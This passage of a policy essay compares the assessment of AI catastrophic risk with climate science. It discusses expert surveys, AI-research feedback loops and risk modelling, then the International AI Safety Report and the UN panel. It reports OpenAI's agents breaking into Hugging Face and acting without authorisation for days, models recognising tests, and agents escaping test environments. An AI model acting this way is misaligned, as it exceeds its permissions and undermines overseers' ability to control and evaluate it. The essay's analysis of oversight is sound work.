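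However, beliefs can be correlated without experts forming two camps. Height and weight are correlated, for example, but both vary continuously. The AI Impacts results look more like a continuous spread. About 49 per cent of respondents gave a probability below 10 per cent, 25 per cent gave one between 10 and 25 per cent, and 26 per cent gave one of 25 per cent or more. The paired groups can't show whether there are two camps, because the institute deliberately left out people with middling views.

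Field also suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Of his respondents, 63 per cent knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Those who knew less about it were more likely to think people overstated the risks. But the correlation was 0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers, and it may arise partly because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The sceptics in the paired groups also kept their view after hearing the arguments in detail.

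Experts can also draw opposite conclusions from the same event. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes their forecasts of when governments will restrict the release of powerful models. When Anthropic voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, some panelists took this as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived and restrictions would soon follow. Others thought governments would have less need to act if companies held back on their own.

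### How much depends on the question

AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave this a 50 per cent chance of happening by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about every occupation, the date was 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so one would expect similar answers, and AI Impacts does not know why they are 56 years apart. This gap is more than ten times the five years by which the first date moved between the 2023 and 2024 surveys.

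The extinction questions were more consistent. DailyAI reports that in 2023, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the version of the question. The choice of respondents can have a larger effect. At a public event at Harvard University, the median answer to a similar question was about 50 per cent, but the audience had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject.

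The word "catastrophe" covers very different outcomes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, seeing one another's reasoning between rounds. They judged 18 of the 24 more than 10 per cent likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. These estimates are higher than the tournament's 3 per cent for the whole century, but their definition of catastrophe included losses of more than 100 billion US dollars, which a bad cyberattack might cause without threatening human survival.

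Some forecasts are of other experts' opinions, not of the event itself. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists what share of their fellow panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23 per cent. Readers could easily mistake this for a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, and the institute's *Introducing LEAP* now reports the result in the wording of the original question.

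### Looking for a counterpart to climate sensitivity

Better wording would remove some of the spread, but the probability of catastrophe would still differ in kind from climate sensitivity. Sensitivity is a property of the Earth, and estimates can approach its true value. A catastrophe either happens or does not, so a century without one would do little to show whether the risk had been 20 per cent or 0.12 per cent. The probability also depends on many things that experts dispute, including how capable AI will become, whether developers can control it and how governments will respond. In this respect it resembles the chance that a particular city will flood in 2100, which depends on emissions and sea walls as well as on sensitivity.

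A more measurable candidate is how fast the length of tasks that AI agents can complete is growing. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need for it, and estimates the length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, but about every 196 days since 2019. The second estimate is 2.2 times the first, a slightly smaller ratio than that between the two ends of the IPCC's range for climate sensitivity.

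Even so, the difference grows quickly over time. In three years, the measured task length would increase about 50-fold at the slower rate and about 5,000-fold at the faster one. The measure is also nearing its limit, because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

A larger problem is that a growth rate measures how fast something is changing, not what drives it or what it will lead to. It is more like the rise of carbon dioxide in the air than the planet's response to it. Two experts could agree that task length doubles every four months and still disagree about whether the resulting systems would be dangerous.

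### Feedback when AI speeds up AI research

The strength of a feedback is a closer match. AI companies use AI systems to write code and run experiments. This helps them build better systems, which can then do more of the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers whether this loop could compress years of progress into months or less. Its many authors include Hinton and Bengio, as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, who have a stake in the subject. The paper concentrates on software because a company can use better software almost immediately, while better chips take years to design and manufacture.

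Much depends on a quantity called the returns to research effort, or r. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that in a period of steady growth it can be estimated from two growth rates:

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Software is twice as efficient if developers need half as much computing power to reach the same capability. If efficiency doubles in the time it takes research effort to double, r is 1.

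Suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that each doubling of efficiency lets a company run twice as many of them on the same chips. The next doubling will take more work, because researchers have already found the easiest improvements. The table shows whether it will take more or less time than the last one, assuming for simplicity that twice as many AI researchers do the work twice as fast.

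| r | Work needed for the next doubling, compared with the last | Time needed with twice the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.4 times | 19% longer |
| 1 | 2 times | The same |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 11% shorter |
| 1.9 | 1.4 times | 28% shorter |

If r is below 1, progress gradually slows. If it is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. Chan and colleagues cite work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three areas of AI research ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed at that level and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would increase tenfold in about a year and a half, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

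Several limits could prevent an explosion in AI progress. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and if these need more computing power as models grow, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an explosion. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, however capable the researchers are. Some tasks may be hard to automate. Suppose two processes each use half of a company's computing power, and AI cuts the amount one of them needs to a hundredth. The total needed falls by only about half, and further progress depends on the process that AI has not improved. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

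### Whether the loop already sustains itself

r describes what would happen after full automation. To assess the loop as it is now, Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by the extent to which more capable AI raises research effort and by the extent to which more efficient software raises capability. If the product is greater than 1, the loop can keep accelerating without more people or chips.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. They take r to be 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. By their figures, tripling efficiency raises the index by about seven points. To sustain an acceleration, each point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They roughly estimate the increase at 9 per cent, so seven points would make researchers a little less than twice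 as productive, and they would need to be about three times as productive.

Multiplying the three numbers gives 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. The 6.5 is the number of index points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7, which makes the units match. The result is close to the feedback factor of 0.65 in climate models, but the similarity is a coincidence. In a simple model where the three numbers stay constant, the gain formula for climate feedback also applies. A loop strength of 0.6 would multiply the growth from everything else by 2.5, and 0.8 would multiply it by 5.

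But all of these inputs are uncertain. If r were 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, the loop strength would be about 1.1 and the acceleration would already be sustaining itself. The evidence on productivity comes largely from self-reports. Technical workers in a METR survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic staff put the gain from one model at about four times. OpenAI reported a hundredfold rise over six months in the share of its research computing that went to AI coding, so research effort may have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. That would make r smaller and the loop weaker.

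Both papers conclude that the loop probably hasn't reached the threshold but is getting stronger. The speed of progress may not reveal when the loop reaches it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the loop with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections, and shows that this number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible. Progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1, for instance because companies are buying more chips.

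### Where the resemblance to climate feedback ends

Researchers can divide the AI loop into processes, estimate each one and combine the estimates, as they do with climate feedback. Experts who disagree about the danger of AI could do this together, because estimating the three numbers doesn't require an opinion about extinction.

The most important difference is that climate feedback is well below the level that would cause runaway warming, while reasonable estimates for AI fall on both sides of the threshold of 1. A range of 0.6 to 1.1 is proportionally narrower than the range for climate sensitivity, but it includes both a moderate speed-up and self-sustaining acceleration.

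The strength of the AI loop also changes as companies automate more of their research, and they could weaken it by choosing to automate less. The response of clouds to warming doesn't depend on such choices. r can be inferred from past growth rates only if growth was steady, which would no longer be true once a strong feedback began. AI companies hold most of the evidence needed for a better estimate. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what share of research spending goes on running AI systems.

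The AI feedback loop also leads less directly to harm than climate sensitivity does. Higher climate sensitivity means more warming, and so more damage. A strong AI loop would mean rapid progress, which might also bring medical cures sooner and speed up research on safety. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI could improve quickly at making algorithms more efficient without becoming much better at other work. Chan and colleagues still think an explosion would raise the risks, partly because people would have less time to notice and correct mistakes. Estimating harm from the loop's strength would require a separate estimate of how well people can control AI and adapt to it.

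Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They expected AI agents to progress from assistants to autonomous developers, but disagreed about what would happen next.

Experts do not agree on whether the loop exists yet. In a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, 26 per cent thought that AI could already improve itself recursively, while 35 per cent thought this was between three and 25 years away, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Some of this disagreement is probably about words, since the poll's description allowed for "reduced" human involvement without specifying how much. Measuring the strength of the loop would avoid that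 problem.

### Whether risk probabilities should guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on estimates of extinction risk at all. An insurer can calculate the risk of a car crash by counting past crashes, but AI has never wiped out humanity, and there is no agreed class of similar events. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from well-tested physics, but there is no comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor think amounts to putting a number on a feeling.

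They do not think a good forecasting record solves the problem, because it is weak evidence of accuracy on very unlikely events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 50 unrelated events, when the true chance is 100 times lower, at one in 10,000. Most likely none of them will happen, but there would be a 60 per cent chance of that even if 1 per cent were correct, so the error could go unnoticed.

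One reply is that climate scientists have also relied on judgement, both for the Charney group's range and in the later interviews about sensitivity. The nuclear industry, too, asks experts to estimate the probability of failures for which it has little data. Governments that ignored every number based on judgement would have had no range for sensitivity in 1979.

This reply shows that judgement can be useful, but not that it is equally reliable in both fields. Climate scientists were estimating a quantity in an equation they all accepted, and other evidence could show they were wrong. Later evidence has practically ruled out the value below 1 °C that one scientist gave in the 1995 interviews. No similar check exists for an expert who puts the risk of extinction at 0.12 per cent or 20 per cent. The IPCC narrowed its range in 2021 by combining lines of evidence, not by averaging opinions.

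Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have a strong case against choosing a policy because the median expert says 10 per cent instead of 5, but a weaker case against using probabilities at all. A government that does nothing is also judging the risk, without stating its judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, which is sensible where such policies exist. But some proposals, such as halting the development of more capable systems, would be very costly, and might be worth it if the risk were 20 per cent but not if it were negligible. Deciding on those proposals requires judging how large the risk is.

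### Splitting a risk into steps

Quantitative risk modelling is an attempt to replace one very difficult judgement with several easier ones. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes it as two connected tasks: setting out the steps by which a hazard could lead to harm, then estimating the likelihood and severity of each. The paper points out that AI companies mostly measure what their models can do, which is only one of the inputs to a risk estimate.

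Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give a procedure they have tested mainly on cyberattacks. Analysts choose a scenario and break it into four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They first estimate these without AI. Next they choose evidence that bears on the effect of AI, such as a benchmark score, and ask experts how AI with a given score would change each quantity. Finally they combine the estimates.

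The following example, with invented figures, is about criminals who lock a company's files and demand payment.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 25 |
| Attempts per group each year | 10 | 20 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of then reaching important files | 50% | 60% |
| Chance that the victim then cannot restore them | 25% | 25% |
| Successful attacks each year | 10 | 37.5 |
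| Damage per successful attack | $2 million | $2 million |
| Damage each year | $20 million | $75 million |

In this example, AI adds $55 million a year in damage. It makes each attempt 1.5 times as likely to succeed and leads to 2.5 times as many attempts, so a test of hacking skill alone would miss the larger effect. Experts who disagree about the total can look down the column to find where they differ. If they think each group using AI would make from 10 to 40 attempts, the annual damage ranges from $37.5 million to $150 million, and counting attempts would be the most useful research.

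Murray and colleagues ask for a range for every number. A computer then picks a random value from each range, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of possible totals. The result is easier to check than a statement that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, the people who built it have to explain why.

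Murray and colleagues explore using language models to make the estimates where there are too few human experts, after comparing the models' answers with those of people. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that when 241 models were given the AI Impacts question, 90 per cent of the answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. That spread is far narrower than among human experts, but close agreement between models is not a good reason to trust them, because they have learned from much of the same text and their errors are unlikely to be independent.

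The procedure has other weaknesses. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no agreement on the best method. Risk models for nuclear reactors assume that engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail, but such a list is much harder to make for an AI system that people use for almost anything. Steps may also depend on one another. If the same careless security makes it easier both to enter a network and to reach its files, modelers have to estimate the probability of reaching the files for networks that attackers have already entered.

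Loss of control is harder to model than cybercrime. Companies could use their own records to estimate how many agents they run and how often one breaks out of its test environment. But nobody has data on how often a breakout would grow into something people could not reverse. If experts differ by a factor of 100 on that step, their estimates of the total risk will also differ by a factor of 100, however carefully they have measured the other steps.

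## What international AI assessments have done so far

Nobody can yet give governments a reliable figure for the chance of losing control of AI, so their scientific advisers have had to describe the risk in words. Two international assessments have tried to do this. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit the British government held in 2023. The other comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations set up in 2025. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel.

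### The International AI Safety Report

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments agreed to support a review of the science on advanced AI. Bengio and his colleagues published an interim version in May 2024 and a full report in January 2025. Because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report to keep up, they added two short updates in autumn 2025, one on new capabilities and one on safeguards. The second full report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), came out on 3 February 2026. More than 100 independent experts worked on it, and it has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to a summary of the same title by the think tank BISI.

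Governments have less influence over this text than over the IPCC's. More than 30 countries and several international organisations nominate experts to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts, but the writers decide what to publish. The UK's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

The 2025 report by Bengio and his colleagues described loss of control as a future scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The report found broad agreement that the systems of the time were not capable enough to cause this, but opinions about the next several years varied greatly. Some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it modestly likely but deserving of attention because the harm could be so severe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* again concluded that current systems lacked the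 necessary capabilities, but added that AI was getting better at working autonomously and that models more often recognised when they were being tested.

This description matches what surveys of AI researchers have found, but readers can't tell from it how many experts hold each view. It would be accurate whether one expert in 100 considered loss of control likely or 50 did. Readers also can't tell what "likely" means. In an IPCC report it means a probability of at least 66 per cent, but an AI expert who uses the word might mean 30 per cent or 90.

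Bengio and his colleagues treated the pace of progress in much the same way. In 2025 they reported that experts disagreed on whether to expect slow, rapid or extremely rapid advances. A year later they said progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. Almost nothing that could happen by 2030 would prove this wrong. The Charney range was wide too, but evidence for a climate sensitivity of 7 °C would have counted against it. A list of possible futures helps a government prepare for each one, but without probabilities the government can't tell which preparations deserve the most money.

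### The United Nations panel

The UN panel began as a recommendation from an earlier UN advisory body. According to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington, that body spent nearly a year looking for gaps in international discussions of AI and concluded that the discussions needed a factual basis. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 with resolution 79/325. In February 2026 it voted 117 to 2 to appoint the members, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

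The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries and serve for three years in a personal capacity. Two are American, despite their government's opposition. At the panel's first meeting in March, Guterres told members they were in a race against time (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). They published a preliminary report on 1 July. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

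The panel's mandate is to document international scientific "consensus and disagreements" and to inform policy without prescribing it. A disclaimer in the United Nations report says the content represents a "broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. Readers therefore know that members may have disagreed, but not how many did or about what. John Beatty objects to joint statements for this reason. The panel could have met his objection by publishing a vote on each main finding.

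The panel does not grade its findings. It uses "likely" in the everyday sense, for example when it says national security considerations are likely to restrict access to the most powerful models. In places it goes beyond documenting evidence. It writes that AI agents are a change that "demands action", and it describes a UN-based platform as a promising place for governments and AI companies to talk.

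It covers disagreement best on the economy. At the low end, it cites estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity (how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital) by less than 1 per cent over ten years. Other forecasts are that AI will raise gross domestic product by 5 to 7 per cent over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. Some of these numbers are for productivity and others for output, and the last depends on AI taking over most tasks, so they do not form a range as estimates of climate sensitivity do.

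The panel then cites a survey with a median of about 1.2 per cent a year by 2030. In the main text it calls this AI's contribution to productivity, but in a footnote it calls the same figure productivity growth, without limiting it to the part due to AI. A reader who relied on the main text might credit AI with growth that would have happened anyway, the kind of mistake attribution studies are meant to prevent. According to the footnote, experts who assumed the same rate of AI progress still differed widely, so most of their dispute was about how labour markets would absorb AI.

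The panel did nothing similar for loss of control. It wrote that the risk grows significantly as AI systems gain more freedom to act, and that existing oversight cannot manage it adequately. It did not mention that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, although its mandate covers that disagreement.

Near the end of the report, the panel lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

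- whether productivity gains on particular tasks will add up to gains for whole economies
- how AI will affect jobs
- how far AI helps non-state groups to misuse chemical and biological technologies
- how much energy, water and other resources AI consumes
- what effects the global AI supply chain has
- whether measures to govern AI work in practice
- how AI affects individuals and societies over time

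The panel's list of seven areas does not include the likelihood of loss of control. The panel offers the areas only as examples, but a government would consult the list to find out where the science is weakest.

Resolution 79/325 also limits the panel to the non-military domain, so the panel can't assess one of the claims that opposing camps of AI experts already agree on, that current systems should not have autonomous control of nuclear weapons.

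### The brief on the Hugging Face incident

The panel presented its preliminary report to governments in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, less than a week before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI already had warning signs, but the panel could not mention them because it could assess only what companies had disclosed. In the report, the panel complained that government experts mostly receive whatever test data developers choose to share.

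Besides annual reports, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can publish thematic briefs on pressing issues. It had suggested the environment and child safety as subjects, but chose the Hugging Face incident for its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief appeared on 21 September, ten weeks after the attack, and was still the only one on the panel's website at the end of the month. According to the brief's web page, the panel does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. It reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, without recommending any.

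The brief acknowledges the disagreement missing from the July report. In a passage quoted in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026), the panel writes that some experts find human extinction or marginalisation plausible, that others dismiss both as highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. This is an improvement, but readers still don't learn how many experts hold each view.

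The panel defines loss of control more loosely than Bengio and his colleagues did in the 2025 safety report. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the United Nations press release for the brief, defines it as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The safety report's definition also requires that there be no clear way to regain control. OpenAI's agents took unauthorised actions for days before the company stopped them, which might qualify under the panel's definition but not under the safety report's. Two experts could therefore agree on everything that happened but disagree about whether control has already been lost.

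Tucker and colleagues think the panel chose the wrong case and misread it. In their view, OpenAI's system did what the company built it to do, and the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a puzzle about AI. They would rather rely on legal liability, which gives governments a reason to act without having to settle the argument about extinction. They also object to describing the agents' written messages as evidence of motives.

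The panel had anticipated some of this. It explained in the brief that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour that resulted from companies' choices. In the press release, it named neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. But it then called agents with their own goals the more serious concern, which many security practitioners would dispute. Tucker and colleagues are right that a court could hold OpenAI liable whatever anyone thinks about the risk of extinction. Liability works less well for the largest risks because, as the panel points out, some losses would be more than a single firm could pay.

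Some news coverage made the brief sound more prescriptive than it was. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* presented it as a call for governments to adapt their safeguards. The same article reports that 22 countries declared that day that AI must remain under human direction. Because the declaration and the brief came out together, the declaration is not good evidence that the panel has influenced governments. Governments are next due to discuss the panel's findings in New York in May 2027, according to Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures*.

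### How the two assessments compare with the IPCC

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Assess published research on climate change | Assess evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military AI |
| Authors | Several hundred volunteer scientists, selected by a scientific bureau | More than 100 independent experts under one chair | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity |
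| Role of governments | Commission reports, approve outlines, nominate authors, comment on drafts | Nominate advisers who comment on drafts | Appoint the members and discuss the results |
| Approval by governments | Line by line for the summary | None | None |
| Treatment of disagreement | Ranges and confidence terms, with disputes described in the chapters | Describes opposing views, but not how many experts hold them | Gives competing economic forecasts; acknowledged disagreement on extinction in September |
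| Uncertainty language | Defined likelihood and confidence terms | Ordinary words for loss of control and the pace of progress | Ordinary words |
| Pace | Every five to eight years | Roughly yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly, with briefs in between |

The AI assessments save a lot of time by not asking governments to approve the text. The United Nations states that the panel's findings are not subject to its review or approval, so delegates cannot delete sentences they dislike, as they can at an IPCC session. But because no government has agreed to the wording, any of them can ignore an inconvenient finding without going back on an agreement. This matters most for the United States, which voted against the panel and has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters.

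The panel's work has probably also received less scrutiny because it was done quickly. The IPCC publishes every reviewer's comment with the authors' reply, whereas the body of the panel's preliminary report does not describe how members settled their differences. This kind of opacity is one of Tucker and colleagues' main complaints. An outside reviewer might have caught the discrepancy between the text and the footnote on productivity.

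Agreement between the two AI assessments is weaker evidence than it looks. Bengio helps to lead both, and the United Nations panel cites the safety report for several findings, including that assurance of safety depends largely on the goodwill of developers. The panel may well repeat any mistake in the safety report.

### The argument about an IPCC for AI

In October 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, wrote in the Financial Times calling for an AI equivalent of the IPCC. With a group that included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, they also published an outline of the proposal through the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. They wanted an independent panel of experts to report regularly on what AI could do, what risks it posed and when those risks might arrive. Like the IPCC, the panel would do no research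 of its own. They argued that lawmakers needed to understand AI before regulating it.

Several of these people had large interests in AI companies, and a call to understand a technology first can become a reason to delay regulating it. The UN panel has since warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. This is a reason not to postpone all regulation until a panel has reported, but governments can pass laws while an assessment is under way.

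The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, opposed the idea. Opponents mainly worry that an official panel would politicise the science and discourage dissent in a young field where the majority may be wrong. The IPCC's history gives this worry some support, since the IPCC left faster ice loss out of its 2007 sea level range when its scientists could not agree on a number. But the IPCC has not stopped Nicholas Lewis and James Hansen from publishing very different estimates of climate sensitivity, and an AI panel could also publish minority opinions. Without a panel, governments would depend more on what AI companies tell them, and those companies have at least as much at stake as a group of academics.

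While some critics fear that a panel would exaggerate the dangers of AI, McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the UN panel takes for granted that every country should adopt AI. The panel warns that a few firms hold too much power, but it also promotes a worldwide expansion that would depend on those firms' money and equipment. He concludes that the panel's questions are political, despite its claim to a strictly scientific mandate.

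McNeil is right about some passages. How much computing power each country has is a factual question, but whether a poor country should spend money on AI depends on what its people value. But a panel can separate the two questions by reporting what happened in countries that adopted AI and leaving the decision to governments. The United Nations panel did this when it reported both a relative fall of about 15 per cent in employment among young American workers in the jobs most exposed to AI and Danish data that showed almost no effect.

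In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), researchers from Carnegie and Oxford University doubted that a single body could meet every need. A UN process could include all countries and cover many subjects, while a smaller group of independent scientists could study the risks of advanced AI in more depth. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes the difficulty they were trying to solve. Its author, Tony Oweke, who previously negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, thinks a scientific body needs enough freedom from politics for its findings to be credible, but enough attention to political realities for governments to use them.

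Several bodies may duplicate each other's work or contradict each other. Duplication is a minor drawback if it exposes mistakes, and contradictions can be informative, provided the bodies use the same definitions. The two existing assessments roughly follow the Carnegie and Oxford plan, but their definitions of loss of control already differ. The UN panel has been faster than critics of the UN might have expected.

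In his proposal for NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, Rishi Bommasani distinguishes between producing evidence, summarising it and forming a consensus about it. Research groups produce evidence and the international assessments have begun to summarise it, but he finds no institution that forms a consensus about it. He wants NeurIPS to run pilot projects that draw on the IPCC's experience.

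Bommasani expects two objections, that AI researchers disagree too much and that policy is not a conference's business. The first is not decisive, because researchers could start with a few narrow claims rather than agree on everything. The second is more serious, because people who publish at NeurIPS know how to build and test AI systems but have no special knowledge of labour markets or law. A conference could still ask them about technical matters, such as whether any existing method reliably keeps AI agents under control. To avoid the low response rate of the AI Impacts survey, NeurIPS could put the question to every author who submits a paper and publish how many chose each answer.

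## Whether the climate structure can be carried over to AI risk

Climate scientists needed more than a count of opinions to agree on the cause of warming and put a range on climate sensitivity. A vote among NeurIPS authors would show only how many hold each view of AI risk. Seven conditions helped the climate scientists. The table compares climate science in 1979, when the Charney group met, with climate science today and with research on AI risk in 2026.

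| Condition | Climate science, 1979 | Climate science now | AI risk, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared theory that links cause to effect | Yes | Yes | For some steps only |
| A quantity defined by convention | Yes | Yes | Several candidates |
| Independent lines of evidence | Few | Yes | Few |
| An object that changes more slowly than the assessment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open data | Partly | Largely | Very little |
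| Experts without a stake in the result | Largely | Largely | Many leading experts have one |
| Forecasts that do not alter what they forecast | For sensitivity, but not for emissions | The same | No |

In 1979 climate scientists had few independent lines of evidence and relied partly on unpublished data, yet their range for climate sensitivity contains today's range. AI researchers therefore don't need to meet all seven conditions before they estimate a range. But climate scientists already had a theory and a stable quantity to estimate, and those are probably the hardest conditions for AI researchers to meet.

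### A theory and something to measure

In the 1850s Eunice Foote and John Tyndall tested how well gases such as carbon dioxide trap heat. Later in the century Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air could warm the surface by 5.7 °C (Hughes, 2024, *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics*). That is above the IPCC's very likely range, which ends at 5 °C, but later scientists could correct his figure without discarding the theory.

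Research on AI catastrophe has no comparable theory. Jackson and colleagues point out that experts dispute both how a disaster would unfold and the numbers that would go into a model of it. Climate scientists mostly dispute the numbers. Two people who use the same equation with different values can settle their argument by measuring something, but they may not agree on what to measure if their equations differ.

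One reply is that engineers have assessed risks without a general theory of disasters. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke a nuclear accident into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. This required knowing how equipment and operators fail, which is much easier to study than a meltdown. AI researchers have no complete list of failures, but they could develop shared theories of single steps, such as how a weak barrier lets an agent reach the internet, without settling the rest of the path to catastrophe.

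A conventional quantity would be much easier to agree on. Climate scientists use a doubling of carbon dioxide because everyone can calculate its effect and compare results, even though nobody expects carbon dioxide to double and then stop. AI policy already has a few conventions, such as the Biden administration's rule that developers report safety tests for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Bommasani notes that regulators can measure training computation reliably, but that it may be a poor guide to risk. Data on how people use a model would be a better guide but are harder to get.

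He also gives an example in which experts agree on what to estimate but disagree about its value. The 2025 safety report found broad agreement that people should judge the danger of openly released models by their "marginal" risk, meaning how much they add to what anyone could already do. Experts still disagree about how large this risk is.

A standard experiment could be the equivalent, for AI agents, of doubling carbon dioxide. Every developer would give each new model the same tasks and tools behind the same barriers, run it 100,000 times and count the runs in which it did something unauthorised. Outside testers would repeat the experiment. The results would be an imperfect guide to ordinary use, because models may behave differently when they detect a test. They would also reveal little about the harm a break-out causes.

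The choice of a headline number can also influence policy. Pearce and Mahony recount a struggle in the 1980s over whether to treat climate change as a global trend or as a set of local risks to manage. The global view prevailed, and some researchers think this drew attention away from adaptation. A headline rate of break-outs could likewise distract governments from job losses or from the power of a few AI companies, because it measures neither.

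### Who holds the evidence

Research on AI agents draws on laboratory tests, incident records, training records and expert judgement, but these lines of evidence may share errors, because AI companies produce much of the first three and experts form their judgements largely by reading about them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three lines of evidence each favour one explanation by three to one. Together they favour it by 27 to one if their errors are independent, but by no more than three to one if all three rest on the same company's mistaken account.

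Victims of attacks could provide a more independent line of evidence. Hugging Face had its own records of the July attack, so a mistake in OpenAI's logs would not affect them. Outside testers could provide another line of evidence if they design their own tests instead of repeating the developer's.

The Charney group also relied on unpublished results, but the researchers who produced them shared them, and other scientists could build their own models. Since then, governments have agreed on ways of collecting data that nobody can gather alone. The IPCC has had a task force since 1999 that writes common methods for countries to count their greenhouse gas emissions, as Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell (2025), in *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, explain. (AMR is antimicrobial resistance, for which governments are planning a similar panel.)

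AI companies could keep a similar inventory, reporting how many times they ran their agents, with which safeguards, and how many runs ended in unauthorised actions. The total number of runs is essential because ten break-outs would be alarming in 1,000 runs but might be reassuring in a billion. Unlike publishing temperature records, publishing every detail of these runs could help attackers, so Jackson and colleagues recommend disclosure in tiers. For example, accredited assessors might read the transcripts while the public sees only the totals.

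Experts could form an epistemic community even if their data were secret. Peter Haas (1992), who defined the term in *Introduction*, requires only that members agree among themselves on how to test a claim, and he doubts that outsiders could judge those tests. Another political scientist, Ernst Haas, wanted tests that people outside the community also accept. His stricter standard is safer for AI, because company researchers could all reach the same conclusion from records nobody else had seen, and governments would have to take their word for it.

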